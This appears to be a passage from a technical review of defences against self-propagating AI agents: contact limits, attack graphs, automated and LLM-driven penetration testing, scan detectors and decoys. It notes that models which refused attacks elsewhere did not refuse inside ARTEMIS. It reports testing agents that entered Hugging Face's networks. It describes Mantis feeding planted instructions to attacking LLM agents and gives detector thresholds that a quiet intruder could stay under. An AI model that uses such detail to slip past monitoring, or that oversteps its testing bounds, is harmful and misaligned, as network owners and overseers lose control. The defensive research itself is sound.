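All of this requires somebody to notice the infection, but *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposes a defence that does not depend on detection. It limits how many different addresses each host can contact over a long period, such as a month. A host that reaches the limit goes offline for a thorough check before it may return.

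To find a safe limit on the total contacts a host can make, suppose that each contact has a probability p of reaching a vulnerable host. A host that makes M contacts then infects Mp others on average. The outbreak is certain to die out if Mp is no more than 1, so the limit has to be at or below 1/p. For Code Red, p was 360,000 divided by 2^32 (the number of internet addresses), which gives a limit of 11,930. For Slammer, with an estimated 120,000 vulnerable hosts, the limit was 35,791. These limits don't depend on the worm's speed. A slow worm takes longer to reach a limit on total contacts, whereas it could avoid ever reaching a limit on contacts per second.

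If each host had been limited to contacting 10,000 addresses, a Code Red outbreak that began with ten infected hosts would have had a 99% chance of ending before it reached 360. Ordinary users would hardly have noticed the limit. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of outside connections from 1,645 hosts at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory and found that 97% had contacted fewer than 100 addresses, while the busiest had contacted about 4,000.

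The scheme works because a worm that scans at random wastes nearly all its contacts, but an agent that examines hosts before attacking them wastes far fewer. The Toronto agent gained control in 44% of attacks and launched a copy in 88% of those, so the chance that an attack produced a new infection, p, was about 39%. The limit 1/p is then about 2.6, and few computers can do their job if they may contact only two others. Repeated attacks on one address also count as a single contact, so an agent can keep returning to difficult hosts without using up more of its limit, and a limit of 11,930 would never take effect.

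But Toronto, with a weakness on every host, is an extreme case. If only one host in 50 has a weakness the agent can use, and the agent can't tell which one in advance, the safe limit rises to 50, even if the agent gets into every vulnerable host it contacts. Judging by the Berkeley traces, many workstations could operate within that limit, although the traces are more than 20 years old and leave out traffic inside the laboratory. So contact limits can still be useful on a well-kept network, but they stop being effective if the agent can identify the weak hosts beforehand, for example from a stolen list of passwords.

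Worm authors were already improving how their worms chose targets in 2001. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent seven of every eight probes to addresses numerically close to its host's, where it was more likely to find another vulnerable machine. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2008), in a journal version of their paper, extended the model to worms that favour some addresses over others. Staniford and colleagues warned that a worm released with a ready-made list of vulnerable hosts could infect most of them within tens of seconds.

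### Highly connected hosts and changing connections

So far we have assumed that every host has the same number of possible targets. On real networks, a few machines, such as backup and software-update servers, connect to many more hosts than most do. An agent is more likely to reach these machines and can reach more hosts from them. If connections are otherwise random, the reproduction number therefore depends on the average of the squared number of connections, divided by the average number of connections.

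In a network of 1,000 hosts with ten connections each, giving ten of the hosts 100 connections instead raises the average only from 10 to 10.9, but it raises the average square from 100 to 199. The ratio of the average square to the average rises from 10 to about 18.3, so the reproduction number goes up by 83%. A removal time that was comfortably short enough before may now be too long. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001) is the classical treatment of networks where connections are extremely unequal. If the busiest hosts gain connections without limit as such a network grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and even an agent that spreads poorly can persist. In the 1,000-host example, a defender who knows which ten hosts have the extra connections can undo the whole increase by protecting them, while protecting ten hosts at random would achieve almost nothing.

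Connections also change over time, so a defender who maps the network at one moment may underestimate b. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) simulated a network of 16,384 nodes. Each node had only one live connection at any moment, but the connections rotated through 14 patterns. An infection starting from one node reached practically all the others in 14 steps, compared with 11 when all the connections were live at once. Fourteen steps can be enough because the number infected could double at every step, and 2^14 is 16,384. A defender trying to keep two halves of the network apart would have seen no connection between them 93% of the time.

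Takashita designed this network to have the blind spot, and found a much milder one in records of how the internet's networks connect to each other. Two years of changes in those records revealed 1.5 to 2 times as many links to block as a single snapshot did. The simulation also had no defender removing infected nodes, so it cannot be used to locate the threshold. The result is still a reason to calculate b from every connection a network permits, including a backup link that opens for an hour each night, and not only from the traffic visible on the day of the survey.

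## How do automated systems probe a network for weaknesses?

The infection rate b in the outbreak model depends on how many hosts a copy of the agent can reach and how many of those have a weakness it can use. A defender can estimate both by attacking the network first, and automated penetration testing makes it practical to do this often. The oldest tools check each host against a list of known weaknesses. Later tools look for chains of weaknesses, and the newest use the same kind of language model that a self-propagating agent would.

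### Scanners and scripted attacks

A *vulnerability scanner* contacts every host, identifies the software and versions running there, and looks them up in a list of published flaws. It is fast enough to cover thousands of machines a month, and it would have found the unpatched Windows computers that WannaCry infected. But checking versions against a list can't reveal an unpublished flaw or a password that an administrator left in a text file. The scanner also treats each flaw separately, so its report doesn't show which ones an intruder could use in succession.

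The 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax shows why the sequence of steps in an attack matters. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) describes how the intruders entered two web servers through a flaw made public two months earlier. On one of them they found plain-text passwords for the database servers, which they used to copy data from 48 databases. A scanner could have reported the first flaw, but not that it gave intruders a route to the databases.

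Another rule-based method is to imitate known attackers. Caldera, a free tool from the American non-profit MITRE, has a library of more than 1,000 actions. A user can run a script modelled on a real criminal or state group against the organisation's own machines to learn which steps set off an alarm, but this tests only the attack in the script. Caldera can also choose its own steps, using planning methods that *HARMer* (2020) describes, such as simulating many random sequences of moves and favouring those that turn out well. However, when Singer and colleagues tried several of its strategies on ten test networks, Caldera captured none of the valuable machines or data and frequently attacked the computer it had started from.

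### Attack graphs

An *attack graph* puts the separate weaknesses on one map. Each point is a host that an intruder might control, and each arrow is a weakness that would take the intruder from one host to another. Take an invented office with five hosts:

| Arrow | From | To | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet | Web server | Unpatched flaw |
| 2 | Internet | Staff laptop | Leaked remote-access password |
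| 3 | Web server | File server | Password stored in plain text |
| 4 | Staff laptop | File server | Staff account with administrator rights |
| 5 | Staff laptop | Backup server | Unpatched flaw |
| 6 | File server | Backup server | Same administrator password on both |
| 7 | Backup server | Customer database | Stored key with full access |

Three routes lead from the internet to the customer database: 1-3-6-7, 2-4-6-7 and 2-5-7. A scanner would report arrows 1 and 5, the two unpatched flaws. Patching both would still leave open the route 2-4-6-7, which contains no software flaws. Only arrow 7, which depends on the full-access key stored on the backup server, lies on all three routes. If the owner removed that key, for instance by having the database send out its own backups, all three routes would be closed.

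Removing arrow 7 is the best fix for the database, but it does much less against a self-propagating agent, which can use any host and could still take the other four machines. No single fix in this office would protect more than one host. Closing both entrances (arrows 1 and 2) would protect all five, at least until somebody brought in a laptop infected elsewhere. An owner who worries about outbreaks should therefore use the program to count the hosts an intruder could reach, as well as to check for a path to the most valuable one.

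Computers can search much larger graphs than this. Incalmo, a testing system described below, tries every route by brute force, which Singer and colleagues found fast enough for networks of hundreds of hosts. Building an accurate graph is harder. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that attack graphs assume full knowledge of the network, but a server that everybody has forgotten won't be in the graph. Full knowledge can also mislead. According to *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing* (2021), planning with it underestimates the effort an attack takes and flags weaknesses that an intruder would be unlikely to find, so it tends towards false alarms. That bias seems fairly harmless against an agent that keeps returning to difficult hosts, because the agent has more time to find those weaknesses.

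### Planning without a map

Real intruders start without knowing a network's layout and learn it as they go. Researchers describe this problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a mathematical model of choosing a sequence of actions without being able to see the system's true state. The planning program assigns a probability to each possible configuration of the network, takes an action, and updates the probabilities based on the result.

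Suppose the program estimates a 30% chance that a host has a certain flaw. A scan detects the flaw in 90% of the hosts that have it, but also reports it in 10% of those that don't. A positive scan raises the probability to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.63), or about 5%. The program can weigh the scan's drawbacks against the failed attacks it would prevent, and it plans several moves ahead in the same way.

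This approach is closer to how a person tests a network, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Ten hosts, each described by five yes-or-no facts, can be configured in 2^50 ways, which is more than a thousand trillion. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* reports that exact planning quickly becomes infeasible as networks grow, and that it was unclear whether the early version, which ran on a simplified simulated network, beat ordinary attack graphs.

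### Learning by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions in a simulated network, receives points for good results, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earned them, so it doesn't have to calculate the whole plan. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the parts of this process. The *state* is the network's hosts and services and the intruder's level of access to each. The *actions* are scans, exploits and attempts to gain higher privileges, and each returns a partial *observation*. The *reward* is positive for progress and negative for costly actions.

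In one common method, Q-learning, the program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose a scan has a reward of −1 but reveals a host, and the best next action is then worth 60. With γ at 0.95, the scan is worth −1 + 0.95 × 60, or 56 points. If the estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1, it rises to 5.6 after the first try and approaches 56 with repetition. The program therefore learns to take steps that bring no immediate reward but lead to later ones.

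A reinforcement learning agent needs a great many tries to learn to probe a network, so researchers train it in simulators such as NASim (2019) and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. These keep a simplified network in memory and run far faster than real machines. However, *NASimEmu* (2023) notes that CyberBattleSim's own developers consider it too simple for real-world use.

A program that trains on one network may also learn only that network, for example that the valuable data is always on the third host. Its training doesn't prepare it for a different number of hosts, or for deciding when to stop looking if the number of valuable machines is unknown. *NASimEmu* therefore generates many variations from one description and tests programs on networks they did not train on, with an emulator that runs more realistic machines. *NASimJax* (2026) generates a new network for each round of training, but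 its baseline tests use at most 40 hosts. The fixed list of actions is at least as serious a restriction, because a program that learned to choose among 20 actions cannot exploit a newly discovered flaw. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024) concludes that small training environments and small sets of actions make a complete penetration test impossible for these specialised programs.

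### Incalmo: a language model as planner

A language model has broad knowledge of software and can write new commands, so it isn't limited to the fixed list. At first this didn't help much on networks. Singer and colleagues tested several existing language-model systems on attacks that required moving through a series of hosts. In the best of these systems, between 47% and 90% of the model's commands were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network, and others were relevant but wrong. The output of earlier commands also accumulated in the model's input, where a useful clue could get lost among thousands of file names.

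Incalmo is a system in which a language model plans the attack and ordinary programs carry it out. The model chooses among five tasks: scanning, moving to another host, raising its privileges, searching a host for information, and copying data out. Incalmo stores what the programs find in a database and updates an attack graph after every step to show possible next moves.

The team tested Incalmo on 40 emulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts. It captured at least one valuable asset in 37 of them, while the best earlier system did so in 3. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. Small models also did well with the framework, but every model failed when the team removed the five tasks, so the framework mattered more than model size. The Toronto researchers reached much the same conclusion about their worm.

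Incalmo captured at least one asset in 37 of the 40 networks, counting a network as a success if any of five attempts worked. That standard suits an attacker, who needs only one way in, but a defender needs to find them all. Incalmo was much weaker at this: even with the five attempts pooled, it reached every valuable asset in only 9 networks. In some runs, the model stopped after capturing one asset. The three networks where it captured nothing had to be scanned from both outside and inside, and the model did not seem to allow for the two scans giving different results. All the tests used known weaknesses, and nobody defended the networks.

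### ARTEMIS on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a working university network with about 8,000 hosts, rather than an emulated network with weaknesses that researchers had put there. They paid ten professionals to attack the university network for at least ten hours each and compared them with several AI systems, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models, and a separate stage checks their findings.

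The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. The scoring favoured severe or technically difficult flaws. By number of valid findings alone, this version would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each. The other version, built on GPT-5 alone, beat five of the ten professionals.

ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a web-based remote-control tool, but ARTEMIS, which handled graphical pages badly, reported only minor faults in it. ARTEMIS did get into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open its page. The team later gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that only the professionals had found, and it then found each at least once. Its main difficulty was apparently recognising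 what to look for rather than carrying out the attack.

The university already scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for repairs, yet the professionals found 49 different valid flaws, and each professional found at least one that gave control of a system. If every flaw was on a separate host, only about one host in 160 was vulnerable, far fewer than in the Toronto network, where every machine had a weakness. But this is a minimum, because one flaw can affect several hosts and ten hours is a short test.

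### The AI Security Institute's ranges

A *cyber range* is an isolated replica of a network, where researchers can repeat the same attack with different models. AISI built one called The Last Ones, with about 20 hosts in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first exploration to the theft of protected data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Neither range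 had active defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would perform against good defences.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This network had endpoint protection, separate login systems for its corporate, management and research sections, and no deliberate path for an attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all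 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models succeeded partly through luck, because a mistake in a router's settings let them reach internal systems from the beginning, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review the network's design, so the router error is a fair example of the kind of mistake that competent people miss. The models also still had to find their own way through the protected systems, which none of AISI's earlier ranges had required.

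Zero Energy's endpoint protection ran automatically, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations to include active defenders.

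For now, some of the more useful evidence on detection comes from a test that AISI ran on a copy of its own cloud platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI gave models the access of an ordinary researcher. One model combined five separate steps into an attack that reached other users' data, and finding it cost less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. Because the owner of a test knows exactly what the agent did, the same exercise can measure how well a network detects attacks as well as how well it prevents them.

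### What a clean test proves

A successful break-in proves that a network has a path to something valuable, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it has none. How much weaker depends on how often the tester finds a path when one exists. Suppose 80% of networks of some kind have such a path. If a tool finds one in 37 of every 40 networks that do, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance that a path exists from 80% to 23%. If the tool finds one only half the time, the chance falls only to 67%. Incalmo's success rate came from networks with planted, known weaknesses, so the second case may be closer to the truth for a real office network.

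The university test suggests that even experts miss many flaws. No professional found more than 13 of the 49, and most were found by only one or two people each. Several testers with different methods should therefore find more than one tester who repeats the same search. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further with each increase in computing, with no sign of levelling off. A test with little computing can therefore find no flaws simply because it stopped early.

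A clean result also goes out of date. If the owner of a network like Zero Energy had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, every attempt would have produced a clean report, but the next model would have got in every time. New flaws and new machines also make a result outdated, even if the attacker's model never improves. Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete, according to Help Net Security.

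### False reports, damage and cost

Every finding needs checking, and AI systems produce more false ones than people do. Nearly all the professionals' findings in the university test were valid, compared with 82% for the better version of ARTEMIS and 55% for the other. In one case ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. AISI found that asking a model to review source code took the least effort to set up, but produced so many doubtful warnings that it used more of the engineers' time than any other method. Letting an agent attempt the attack gave fewer but more reliable results, because a successful attack is strong evidence that the weakness is real.

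Attempting the attack can also do damage. A large scan may overload a service, and some tests alter the data they touch. Lin and colleagues had a researcher watch every session, ready to end it, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. Nothing went wrong, but the IT staff let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the test can't show whether the university's defences would have stopped ARTEMIS. AISI avoided the danger to live services by attacking a copy, though a copy may differ from the original. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face's networks in July 2026 were also being tested, which is a good reason to put hard limits on where a testing agent can send traffic. Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* proposes scoring agents on whether they keep systems running as well as on what they find, and one of its two trial cases is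 a simulated water-treatment plant.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 at $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional, but that version beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who monitored it. An organisation that would otherwise test once a year would still save money, though more from being able to repeat the same test a week later than from the lower hourly rate.

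### The same tools in an attacker's hands

ARTEMIS and Incalmo are both free to download. Singer and colleagues argue that similar tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers, and they told the leading model companies about their results before release. Lin and colleagues add that attackers could easily build such tools themselves. This is probably true of skilled attackers, but it is less reassuring about unskilled ones. Lin and colleagues also observed that models which refused to attack the network in other frameworks did not refuse in ARTEMIS. The defenders' advantage also depends on fixing the weaknesses they find before someone else finds them.

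Defenders may have a few months to find weaknesses in their networks before attackers can find them with open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. An organisation that tests itself with the best closed model can therefore learn roughly what a self-propagating agent with an open-weight model might find later. However, defenders may not have access to the closed model's full abilities. AISI ran its tests with the safeguards off, while the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks that can hinder a defender testing a network as well as a criminal attacking one.

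## How do rule-based defences detect and slow an intruder?

Penetration tests miss some weaknesses, and fixing the ones they find takes time, so a network also needs defences that work during an attack. Most of these defences apply rules that people wrote in advance, often within a fraction of a second. A self-propagating agent needs to reach other machines, gain access to them, obtain computing power and launch a copy of itself. How effective a rule is depends on which of these steps it blocks and whether the agent can find another way to complete that step.

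### Segmentation and zero trust

Segmentation limits which machines the agent can reach. The simplest form uses firewalls to divide a network into a few large zones. *Micro-segmentation* draws a boundary around each machine or small group. Suppose a payroll server only needs to accept connections from six finance department computers and connect to one backup server. Its rules allow those seven routes and block everything else, a policy called *default deny*. A copy of the agent on a sales laptop then can't connect to the payroll server to check it for weaknesses.

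These rules can stop an attack without recognising it, so they work on new attack code as well as old. For that reason, segmentation probably carries over from fixed-code worms to agents better than any other rule-based defence. An intruder can still use routes that have to stay open or that were left open by mistake. A copy on one of the finance computers can still attack the payroll server, and in AISI's Zero Energy range a wrong router setting exposed internal systems that the designers meant to protect.

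Zero trust protects the open routes by checking identity and permission at every request, so it mainly denies access. How much it helps depends on what the check accepts as proof. In the Toronto trials, Guan and colleagues had the copies pool the passwords they stole, so one copy could log in with a password that another had found moments earlier on a different machine. A check that required only a password would have let it in, but also requiring a registered device would have stopped it, unless the copy was running on that device. In that case, the main protection left is to give the device's user very few permissions.

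Segmentation can also deny an agent computing power, because a copy on a payroll server with default-deny rules cannot reach a model running on another machine.

Some of the best evidence for default deny comes from how the Toronto team contained its own experiment. Rules outside the agent's control blocked traffic leaving the test network, a server supplied stored copies of software so that the agent appeared to have internet access, and a monitoring program restored any rule that stopped working. The agent did not spread outside the test network in any of the 15 trials. However, a company can't block nearly all traffic as the owners of a test network can, because it has to communicate with customers and suppliers.

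### Signatures

Content filters look for patterns called signatures. They can deny the agent access if a signature matches an exploit in network traffic, or stop it from launching if a signature matches its files as they arrive on a host.

Signatures can catch intruders that do too little to stand out. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) tested a statistical detector, described below, on a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. Signatures had identified 32 worm-infected outside machines that each contacted at least four of the laboratory's addresses. The statistical detector flagged 27 of them. The other five had probed too few addresses for it to reach a decision. But a signature for an exploit works only once the exploit is sent, so the laboratory could recognise a worm only after the worm had found a web server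 and attacked it. Other infected machines may have searched the network without triggering a signature.

Even when an agent writes new exploit code for each host, some of the attack may be predictable. For a known software flaw, a rule can describe the malformed request that any exploit has to send. Signatures for the agent's own program may not last, because a criminal might add code that changes the program's form from copy to copy, which the Toronto team left out. Signatures are almost useless against a stolen password, because the login looks just like a genuine one.

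### Thresholds for scanning

An intruder usually has to find out which machines exist before it can attack them. It does this by *scanning*, which means trying many addresses to see which ones respond. Rules with anomaly thresholds count these attempts and flag a machine that makes too many. This can limit the agent's reach by exposing a copy while it is still looking for targets.

An early system, the Network Security Monitor, flagged any source that contacted more than 15 addresses within a set time. Snort, a free intrusion detection program, by default flagged a source that contacted five addresses within a minute. Such rules are easy to understand, but their thresholds are hard to set well. A low threshold flags search engines and other programs that legitimately contact many machines, while a high one misses cautious intruders, who may scan too slowly to exceed the count within the time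 allowed.

Bro, another detection program, improved on this by counting only failed connections for common services such as web and mail. A scanner guesses addresses, so it fails more often than people, who usually connect to addresses that work. Bro's default threshold was 100 addresses, which the Berkeley laboratory had lowered to 20, but a scanner had already learned a good deal about the network by the time it reached the threshold.

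### The sequential test

Jung and colleagues replaced the fixed count with a calculation updated after every connection. They had noticed that for most outside machines, either nearly all connections succeeded or nearly all failed.

The test compares two hypotheses, that a machine is ordinary and that it is a scanner. Suppose an ordinary machine's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%. A scanner's connection is then four times as likely to fail as an ordinary machine's (0.8/0.2) and a quarter as likely to succeed (0.2/0.8). The detector starts with a ratio of 1, then multiplies it by 4 after each failure and by 1/4 after each success. It counts only the first attempt to reach each address.

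The thresholds depend on the error rates the defender will accept. To detect scanners with a probability of 0.99 and wrongly flag ordinary machines with a probability of no more than about 0.01, the detector declares a machine a scanner when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that these thresholds work because a scanner is at least 99 times as likely as an ordinary machine to produce any series of outcomes that brings the ratio to 99. Across all such series, the share of ordinary machines flagged is therefore at most 1/99 of the share of scanners flagged.

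Four failures in a row take the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which is past the threshold. A success cancels one failure, so if a scanner's second contact succeeds, its ratio is 1 after two contacts and the detector flags it only after four more failures. The detector flags a machine once its failures outnumber its successes by four, and clears it once its successes outnumber its failures by four.

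A scanner that fails 80% of the time needs about 6.6 contacts on average to reach that point. The paper's approximation, which ignores the overshoot from 99 to 256, gives 5.4. Real scanners at the laboratory needed about four, since almost all their contacts failed. The next table compares the three methods on that day's traffic, excluding the known worms and some traffic that firewalls had already blocked.

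| Method | Scanners flagged, of 813 | Ordinary machines flagged, of 2,811 | Average addresses contacted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | 780 | 30 | 4.1 |
| Bro, threshold of 20 | 121 | 0 | 21.4 |
| Snort, five in a minute | 91 | 57 | 14.1 |

The comparison somewhat favours the sequential test. Jung and colleagues had no independent record of which machines were scanners, so they labelled 692 of the 813 scanners partly by their high proportion of failed connections, which is what the test measures. They acknowledge that this is nearly circular. The gain in speed is more convincing, because the test needed only about a fifth as many contacts as Bro to catch all 121 scanners that Bro had found. Most of its false alarms were web crawlers and *proxies*, which pass on traffic for many users.

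### What a quiet agent leaves to count

The test relies on failed connections, so an agent that makes few of them is harder to detect. By the paper's approximation, the average number of contacts needed to detect a scanner rises from 5.4 to 11.8 if 40% of its contacts succeed instead of 20%. An intruder that succeeds 80% of the time looks like an ordinary machine to the test, which will usually clear it.

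An agent that already knows which machines exist comes close to this. In Toronto, each new copy received a list of the remaining targets from the copy that launched it, so later copies had less searching to do. The test would also have missed their many failed attacks, because it records only whether a connection opens, and an agent can connect to a server and then spend hours failing to break into it. To count those failures, a defender needs other records, such as rejected logins and application errors caused by malformed requests.

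Ordinary connection failures also make detection difficult. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that hosts and services on many networks constantly appear and disappear. For example, a laptop's connection fails when it looks for a printer that somebody has switched off.

Micro-segmentation should make the test more effective because it turns some of the agent's successful connections into failures that the detector can count. On a flat network, a copy can connect to any machine it knows about. With default-deny rules, most of those attempts fail, and a copy that doesn't know which routes are open has to find out by trying them.

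### Limits on new connections

A defender can also slow a host down without deciding whether it is infected. In 2002 Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed limiting how fast a machine can contact new addresses. Connections to recently contacted addresses go through at once, while others wait in a queue that releases about one a second. Most users wouldn't notice the limit, because their machines rarely contact new addresses faster than that for long.

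Limiting how many addresses a machine can try each second gives defenders much more time against a fast worm. Code Red tried about six addresses a second, so a limit of one a second on every infected server would have cut its infection rate from 1.8 an hour to 0.3. Defenders would then have had more than three hours to remove an infection and still contain the outbreak, instead of 33 minutes.

Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, made the limit on new contacts depend on whether connections succeed. A host spends a credit whenever it contacts a new address and earns credit back when the connection succeeds, while a version of the sequential test decides whether the host is infected. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, applied sequential testing to the rate of new contacts,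 which could detect a fast worm even if its connections succeeded.

All these limits restrict the agent's reach, but they do much less against a slow agent like the Toronto one. Scanning a network of 65,536 addresses at one a second would take about 18 hours, which is a useful delay if the agent scans before its first attack. But contacting 33 known machines at that rate would take about half a minute, which is no obstacle to an agent that takes days to spread.

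### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a network records 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones will raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking a day's alarms takes more than 800 hours, or over 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

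Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, because catching every malicious event would add just one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

The sequential test has the same problem. It measures how much more likely a scanner is than a harmless machine to produce a series of failures, but doesn't account for how common scanners are. By Jung and colleagues' classification, about two-thirds of the outside machines that contacted the Berkeley laboratory were hostile or suspect, so four straight failures were almost conclusive. Inside a company, perhaps one machine in 1,000 is infected. Four failures then raise the odds of infection from 1:999 to 256:999, a probability of only about 20%.

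One remedy is to require two different warning signs. If two detectors like the one above make independent errors, both will flag about 98 of the 100 malicious events, but only ten ordinary ones. But real errors are rarely independent. For example, a backup server that contacts every machine at midnight and copies large files may set off both detectors every night.

Another remedy is to use a much stricter detector, since a single intruder causes many events and a defender needs to catch only one. A detector that flags 10% of malicious events and one ordinary event in a million would give about ten true alarms and ten false ones a day. If it catches or misses each malicious event independently, the probability of missing all 100 is about 0.003%. It would do far worse against an agent that hides every action in the same way, because a method that concealed one event would also conceal the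 rest.

### Decoys

Decoys reduce false alarms because legitimate users have no reason to touch them. A *honeypot* is a decoy machine or service that does no real work. A *canary credential* is a password or key that gives no access and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Decoys can expose a copy of the agent when it searches for targets or tries to gain access.

Enough decoys could contain an outbreak. Suppose a copy chooses targets at random from N real machines and D decoys, and the defender isolates it as soon as it touches a decoy. On average, it will attack N/D real machines first. If each of those attacks produces a new copy with probability p, the reproduction number is pN/D, and the outbreak dies out if D is larger than pN. In Toronto, p was about 39% and N was 33, so 13 decoys would have been enough. On a network where only one machine in 50 has a usable weakness, about one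 decoy for every 50 machines would be enough. This assumes that the agent can't tell decoys from real machines and has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The first decoys designed for language models interfered with the intruder as well as raising an alarm. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a system that used decoy services. Mantis waited until an agent had broken into a decoy, which was good evidence of hostile intent, and then returned misleading text meant to redirect the agent's model. In one mode, the text sent the agent into an endless tree of fake folders. In another, it got the agent to open its own machine to the defender.

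The tests used three attacking agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three practice machines rated "very easy". Without Mantis, the agents broke in at least six times out of ten in every configuration, and usually nine or ten. With Mantis, they succeeded in under 3% of runs, and the planted text achieved its purpose in about 95%. Mantis failed mostly when an agent struggled to exploit the decoy and turned to another service, which might be the real one.

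These results are now mainly of historical interest. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions and build the same resistance into the software around them. Counterattack is also a poor choice against a self-propagating agent, because the attacking machine usually belongs to an earlier victim, and breaking into it raises legal and ethical problems. The endless folders make more sense, because a copy exploring them isn't attacking anything else. But the Toronto agent could spend only a limited number of steps on each stage of an attack, so a similar agent would eventually leave.

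*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents a wider set of text-based defences that hide real assets from the model, plant attractive false ones and set traps. Its tool embeds text in the network's own assets, whereas *Mantis* put its text in separate decoy services. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) presents a design that lures an attacking agent into an isolated copy of the system, where it can do no harm.

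### Decoys against newer models

Newer tests suggest that decoys still work on language models, though their placement matters a good deal. The security company Horizon3.ai compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human specialists in simulated attacks. Its *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) concludes that deception still works on AI, but for different reasons than on people. The human testers fell for the decoys about 37% of the time, according to hrbrmstr's blog post on the study, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026).

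A smaller experiment, *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), distinguished what decoys prevent from what they only detect. It used a mock database with a diagnostic page that leaked a real access key. In the first trials, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored a fake backup file and a fake internal service, read the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. It did not need to explore the decoys because it had already found the real key.

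Ghifiardi then put the bait where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with a four-billion-parameter model:

| Diagnostic page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
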